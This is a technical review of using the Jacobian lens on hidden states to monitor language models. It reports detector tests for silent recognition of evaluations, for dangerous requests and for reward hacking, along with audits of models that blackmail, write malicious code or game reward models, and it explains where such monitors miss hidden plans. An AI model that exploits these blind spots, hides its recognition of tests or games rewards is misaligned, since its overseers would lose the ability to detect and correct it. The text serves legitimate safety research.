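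Later layers can also restore a concept that we ablate. If we ablate "France" at one layer but the state still represents croissants and the Louvre, a later layer can infer "France" again. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on splitting concept vectors suggest that Claude can do this, because later layers seemed to write a changed concept into the J-lens directions. Ablating a concept across many layers is therefore more reliable than ablating it at one.

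A model can also store an intermediate result in its own text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 school maths problems while ablating its strongest J-lens vectors. The model's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that writing the steps down reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

Few layers remain after a late change to repair it, so repair is less likely to explain why the change has a small effect. If repair were the only factor, ablations would have a larger effect in later layers. A more likely explanation for the smaller effect of changing a concept late is that the model has already used the concept or keeps another copy of it.

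### Interpreting a small effect

A small effect shows only that a change of this size and direction, at this layer, did little to the measured outcome. The effect could be small for several reasons even if the state still contains the concept, and each reason suggests a different test.

| Possible reason for a small effect | Is the concept still in the state? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already computed the answer from it | Possibly | Make the same change at earlier layers |
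| The change is small compared with the state | Yes | Scale the change to the state's length |
| The model stores the concept in another direction | Yes | Build the direction by another method, such as averaging states |
| Later layers restore the concept | Yes | Hold its components fixed in all later layers |
| The change affects only confidence or later words | Yes | Compare full probabilities and let the model continue |
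| Late layers have removed the concept | No | Train a probe on late states |

A large effect doesn't prove that the concept was there, either. Adding enough of the direction for "zebra" to the final state makes the model output "zebra", even if the text had nothing to do with zebras. A large effect from an ablation is better evidence, because removing a component that is already zero changes nothing. But J-lens vectors overlap, so ablating "zebra" can also remove part of "horse".

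## What a Jacobian-based monitor can and cannot detect

Researchers can investigate a suspicious word in a readout by ablating its direction and rerunning the model. When a model is monitored during use, the decision to investigate has to be based on the readout alone.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, preprint) gives one reason for wanting such a monitor. A safety test means little if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, and the usual check is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. So a decline in such remarks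 doesn't show that a model recognises fewer tests.

### From word lists to a score

The monitor applies the lens at chosen layers and positions. Reading a 1,000-token prompt at 25 layers produces 25,000 ranked lists. That is too many for a person to read, so a program reduces them to a number, usually using words chosen in advance.

The simplest score counts words from a fixed list. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, uses 170 words for danger, illegality and refusal. It counts how many of them are in the top 100 at each layer and adds up the counts across layers. A second version weights a word at rank $r$ by $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so rank 1 is worth 1, rank 3 is worth 0.5 and rank 100 is worth about 0.15.

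With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 170 words unrelated to the text would produce about $170 \times 100/150{,}000 \approx 0.11$ hits per layer by chance, or about four over 35 layers. The count is therefore informative only when compared with the count for harmless prompts.

Donnelly and colleagues instead add up the probabilities the lens assigns to words such as "test" and "benchmark", take the logarithm of the sum, and average it over layers. Some versions subtract the same quantity for words about ordinary use, such as "customer", or for unrelated words, such as "bicycle". *U-Space*, also a preprint, averages the J-lens vectors of words expressing doubt, subtracts the average for words expressing certainty, and measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the result, so it needs no ranking.

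The Jacobian adds one matrix product per layer. In the largest GPT-2, this takes 2.56 million multiplications per token. The layer has about 12 times as many weights, so the extra work is roughly 8%. Ranking the whole vocabulary takes about 80 million multiplications, over twice the work of the layer, because it uses all 50,257 unembedding rows. A monitor that uses only the raw scores of 170 words can avoid this by storing their J-lens vectors and computing 170 inner products, but computing ranks or probabilities still requires scoring the whole vocabulary.

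### Where the monitor reads

Readouts from early layers are mostly noise and those from the last layers mostly show the next token, so most monitors read the workspace layers. Donnelly and colleagues average over layers 24 to 58 of a 64-layer model, the band that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Because they took the band from earlier work, Donnelly and colleagues couldn't pick whichever layers happened to score best.

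*U-Space* measures its score at two-thirds of the model's depth and checks that choice by repeating the measurement at every layer. How well the score separated wrong answers from right ones varied substantially with depth, and it worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Replacing the Jacobian lens with the R-lens didn't improve results in the early layers. These findings support reading before the output layers, but they come from one set of sampled responses and concern only wrong answers. The pattern across layers could be different for detecting misconduct.

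A monitor that reads only the last token of a prompt could also miss a concept that is present earlier and affects the reply. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked it to report what it noticed. "Elephant" was among the top words read out at a comma in the prompt. When they made the reply begin by claiming to have detected a thought, "elephant" was also the most likely name for it. They then added the vector for "lightning" at that comma, and the model reported lightning, but only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

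A monitor that reads the workspace layers can also miss decisions made after them. If a model settles on "approve" or "reject" only in the last few layers, the readout there shows a word that is about to appear in the text anyway, so the lens gives no extra warning. If the reason for the choice also forms late, the readout may never show it.

How much this matters depends on how long the action takes. Attention in a given layer reads what earlier positions held on entering that same layer. Anything that first forms at 95% of depth can therefore reach only the layers above 95% at later positions. Lower layers receive it only through the token the model wrote. To carry out a plan over many words, the model must then infer it from the text or work it out again, and much of that work would happen in layers the monitor covers. A choice that takes one token, such as which of two tools to use, doesn't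 have to be inferred or worked out again.

Some evidence suggests that late states contain useful information. Donnelly and colleagues trained six probes on sentences in which the original model remarked on being tested, then chose the best layer for each probe at each position. At the end of the model's reasoning, four of the six worked best in the last two layers, outside the band used for the lens. However, these probes performed close to chance at that position on the fine-tuned model they were meant to monitor. The result is a reason to test late probes alongside the lens, but it doesn't show that they would catch what the lens misses.

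### Audits of Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to look for unspoken reactions in safety evaluations. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in readouts even when the model's text didn't state these thoughts. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in some cases. Ablating the directions for recognising a test sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

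Nanda finds the words persuasive but has doubts about the ablation. In one of these evaluations, the model has a chance to blackmail someone. Ablating the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate silent recognition from written recognition. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never blackmailed anyone, even in responses that didn't mention a test.

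The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. One tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". The other had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Its readouts contained "reward" and "bias".

The second result impressed Nanda because many researchers had taken a long time to work out what was wrong with that model. But he warns that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to make it represent that behaviour in every context, so naturally occurring misconduct may be harder to find. The malicious-code result impressed him less because he suspects that such misalignment leaves a prominent, easily detected direction.

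In another case, Claude read web search results that contained planted instructions, and the lens showed that Claude had recognised them as an attack. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript. Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. Nanda says the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at finding reward hacking, where a model games its score instead of doing the task. He suggests that the word "reward" may be too ambiguous to identify reward hacking.

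These audits show that the lens can point investigators to a hidden cause. They don't provide the rates of misses and false alarms that someone running a monitor would need.

### Detector tests

Most of the tests below report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader describes a preregistered test of Neuronpedia's ready-made lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that follows hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, presumably an AUC, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens outperforms the classifier.

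As a control, the commenter attached the same labels to matching prompts without hints. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter calls chance, but the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies entirely above 0.5. The lens may have weakly detected something other than the hint. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the lens still scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 when a random stretch of text was removed. These figures cover one model and come from a comment, not a reviewed paper.

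#### Recognising an evaluation

Detectors of silent evaluation awareness are hard to test because researchers rarely know which prompts the model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to label those prompts, by fine-tuning it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. They built the detectors on the original model, which had not learned this meaning of the sign, and read hidden states from before the sign appeared.

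The table gives the AUCs for two lens scores measured just before the model begins its reasoning. The first compares words about evaluation with words about ordinary use. The second reimplements a score from Gurnee and colleagues that uses the words "fictional" and "simulation".

| Prompts | Evaluation words minus ordinary-use words | "Fictional" and "simulation" |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real users' requests | 0.821 | 0.676 |
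| BBH: reasoning problems | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench: prompts with varying signs of a test | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers: hypothetical scenarios | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The median of 0.717 is the best result from 22 lens scores at 11 positions, and the researchers picked it using the same data, so it is likely to be somewhat too high. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661. The best result for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, was 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is reliable.

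The BBH figure warrants particular caution because a detector could do well on BBH by recognising the format of the question. The prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973.

The label also captures only one kind of awareness, the recognition of exam-like questions. The fine-tuned model produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 0.2% of prompts in which an AI agent has an opportunity to misbehave. Across prompts, the sign correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (0.42) but not with its remarks about an evaluator's intentions (−0.09). "Fictional" describes a staged scenario better than an exam. The score of 0.531 is thus good evidence that this readout doesn't detect exam recognition, but weak evidence about whether it works for staged scenarios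 such as the blackmail test.

However, when the system prompt included a statement that no evaluation was taking place, the model produced the sign on less than 1% of prompts in every dataset, so the sign isn't just a response to question formats.

#### Uncertainty and reward hacking

*U-Space* offers some evidence that a lens can detect more than the words in the text. On Gemma 4, among responses of similar length, the lens's measure of doubt predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.663, which is only moderate accuracy. Counting words of doubt in the written reasoning gave an AUC of 0.521, hardly better than guessing.

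An appendix applies the same method to reward hacking, using 100 pairs of responses that cover 33 ways of cheating. In one pair, the honest response explains photosynthesis clearly, while the cheating response tells the judge that it deserves a high score for clarity. The researchers built a direction from 70 pairs and tested it on the other 30, getting AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on three models. When they held out entire methods of cheating, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.97. Response length alone gave an AUC of about 0.6.

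The researchers got these high scores by feeding finished responses to the models, so no model had decided to cheat. The words that defined the direction included "joke", "absurd" and "grotesque". The detector did best on cheating that reads as ridiculous and worst on cheating that looks ordinary, such as plausible invented citations. It therefore detects strangeness more than an intention to cheat. The paper warns that its uncertainty readout is not a calibrated safety detector.

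#### Recognising a dangerous request

Prosvirnin and colleagues compared 313 forbidden requests with 320 harmless ones that also contained alarming words. They calculated the word-list score at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They also used an automatic grader to judge how many of the model's responses to the forbidden requests were harmful.

| Model | AUC for dangerous requests | Responses graded harmful |
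|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B modified to stop refusing | 0.593 | 90% |

The model with extra safety training recognised dangerous requests as well as the others did, yet the grader marked 35% of its responses as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this partly to the grader, which gives its lowest harm scores to plain refusals. This model tends to explain that a request is illegal and then offer a safer alternative.

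The modified model is a more serious problem for monitoring. It gave the most harmful responses, but its readouts distinguished dangerous requests least well, so this score would give the weakest warning for it. The researchers conclude that the model only weakly recognises danger internally. But their word list combines words for danger with words for refusal, and earlier work they cite found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. The model might still recognise danger and have lost only the refusal words.

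A high score also doesn't mean that the model intends harm. A model that recognises a dangerous request should score high even if it refuses, so this kind of alarm flags dangerous requests without predicting how the model will respond.

### Limits and replies

Practised behaviour may not use the format that the lens reads. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude still wrote fluently when its J-lens directions were suppressed, and it predicted an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the readout. The monitor might therefore miss a harmful habit that worked the way grammar does.

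One reply is that harm which requires planning in an unfamiliar situation is less like grammar. Claude's two-step reasoning nearly collapsed without its strongest J-lens directions, so a new plan with several steps would probably need them too. This reply is weaker for small models, because *JLence* couldn't reproduce the collapse in them. The word "secretly" appeared in the malicious-code model even though training had already instilled the behaviour, which is also mildly reassuring.

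The second limit is that many important concepts have no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions, including a template lens, that can capture some longer words and phrases. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion ordered pairs, so it isn't practical to rank every phrase as the basic lens ranks every token. Someone has to propose candidates or find a way to narrow the search.

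Tokens from other languages can cover some concepts that have no single English token. Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and his collaborators found these tokens in readouts for ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues. Subtracting the tokens' vectors also seemed to make the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading, though Nanda calls these results preliminary. A detector can also be built from labelled examples. *U-Space* had no ready-made word list for reward hacking and built its detector from the contrast between honest and dishonest responses.

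A third kind of miss occurs when a direction's effects cancel out in the average across contexts. Lenses that average differently may recover some of these effects, but the monitor's readout doesn't show which directions have cancelled. A probe trained directly on hidden states provides a separate check because it doesn't use averaged Jacobians.

Some decoded word lists are also hard to interpret. *U-Space* gave Qwen3.5 problems written in English that were missing a piece of information, then decoded the resulting change in its hidden state. Of the top 15 words, 14 were Chinese or Russian, and most meant "cannot" or "impossible". The other was "inability", at rank 13. Prosvirnin and colleagues use a multilingual word list because an English one would have missed nearly all of these words.

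Nanda suggests giving the top ten words from every layer and position to a language model and asking it what stands out. This would make the lists easier to search, but a language model can produce a plausible interpretation of noise, so its reports would need the same controls as the word lists.

### Clean and alarming readouts

For the monitor to reveal a model's harmful plan, the plan must be in a format that the lens reads, its effects must survive averaging, it must correspond to a recognisable word, and that word must rank highly somewhere the monitor looks. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently, the monitor would catch only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of cases. When any condition fails, the readout looks the same as that of a model with no such plan.

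An alarm is different because a word has to appear for it to go off. To compare the two, let $D$ be the probability of an alarm when the model is misbehaving, and $F$ the probability when it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by

$$\frac{D}{F},$$

and a clean readout multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-D}{1-F}.$$

If $D > F$, an alarm changes the odds by a larger factor than the absence of an alarm does whenever $D + F < 1$, that is, whenever the share of bad cases the monitor misses is larger than the share of good cases it flags.

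AUCs don't determine $D$ and $F$, because both depend on the threshold. For example, suppose the scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, and we set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of good cases. The table uses two AUCs from the tests above.

| AUC | Bad cases caught | Effect of an alarm on the odds | Effect of a clean readout on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.717 (evaluation awareness) | 6.5% | × 6.5 | × 0.94 |
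| 0.975 (dangerous requests, Gemma-2-9B) | 67% | × 67 | × 0.33 |

With the weaker detector, we learn almost nothing from a clean readout. We learn more from an alarm, but most alarms may still be false. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, an alarm raises the probability that a conversation is bad from 0.1% to about 0.6% with the weaker detector and to about 6% with the stronger one.

The calculation assumes a low false-alarm rate, which real readouts may not achieve. The copying experiments produced almost no false alarms, but in each trial only one particular word at rank 1 counted as a detection. A monitor that accepts any of 170 words in the top 100 has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

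A word in the readout can also reflect something real in the hidden state without meaning what the monitor's designer assumes. Gurnee and colleagues report that mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. A conversation about safety testing could therefore put "test" in the readout whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Similarly, "fictional" also appears when Claude plays a character other than itself. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* showed, using matched true and false beliefs, that hedging words can come from a prompt's wording.

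The evidence that an alarming word reflects something in the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reveals misconduct. Before acting, an investigator can check whether the word also appears for a matched prompt without the suspected cause, and whether changing the word's concept in the middle layers affects the behaviour.

### How far researchers would rely on it

Gurnee and colleagues present the lens as a natural tool for safety audits, but believe it captures the model's workspace only approximately and incompletely. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their test is not a safety certification. They recommend the test as a screening step before researchers examine how the model behaves.

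Nanda considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders and easier to use. He would run it early in an investigation to suggest explanations for a suspicious action, and rely on it less to confirm them. If the lens showed signs that a model had recognised an evaluation as a test, but the model had not mentioned a test, he would become moderately more confident that it had recognised one.

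He also sees such tools as a backup to reading a model's written reasoning. Current models have to write down many intermediate steps on the hardest tasks, but more capable models may need to write down fewer. He argues that even unreliable methods are worth combining because their results can confirm one another. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. Two lenses that use the same averaged Jacobians and vocabulary can miss the same concept, while a probe trained on labelled examples relies on neither.
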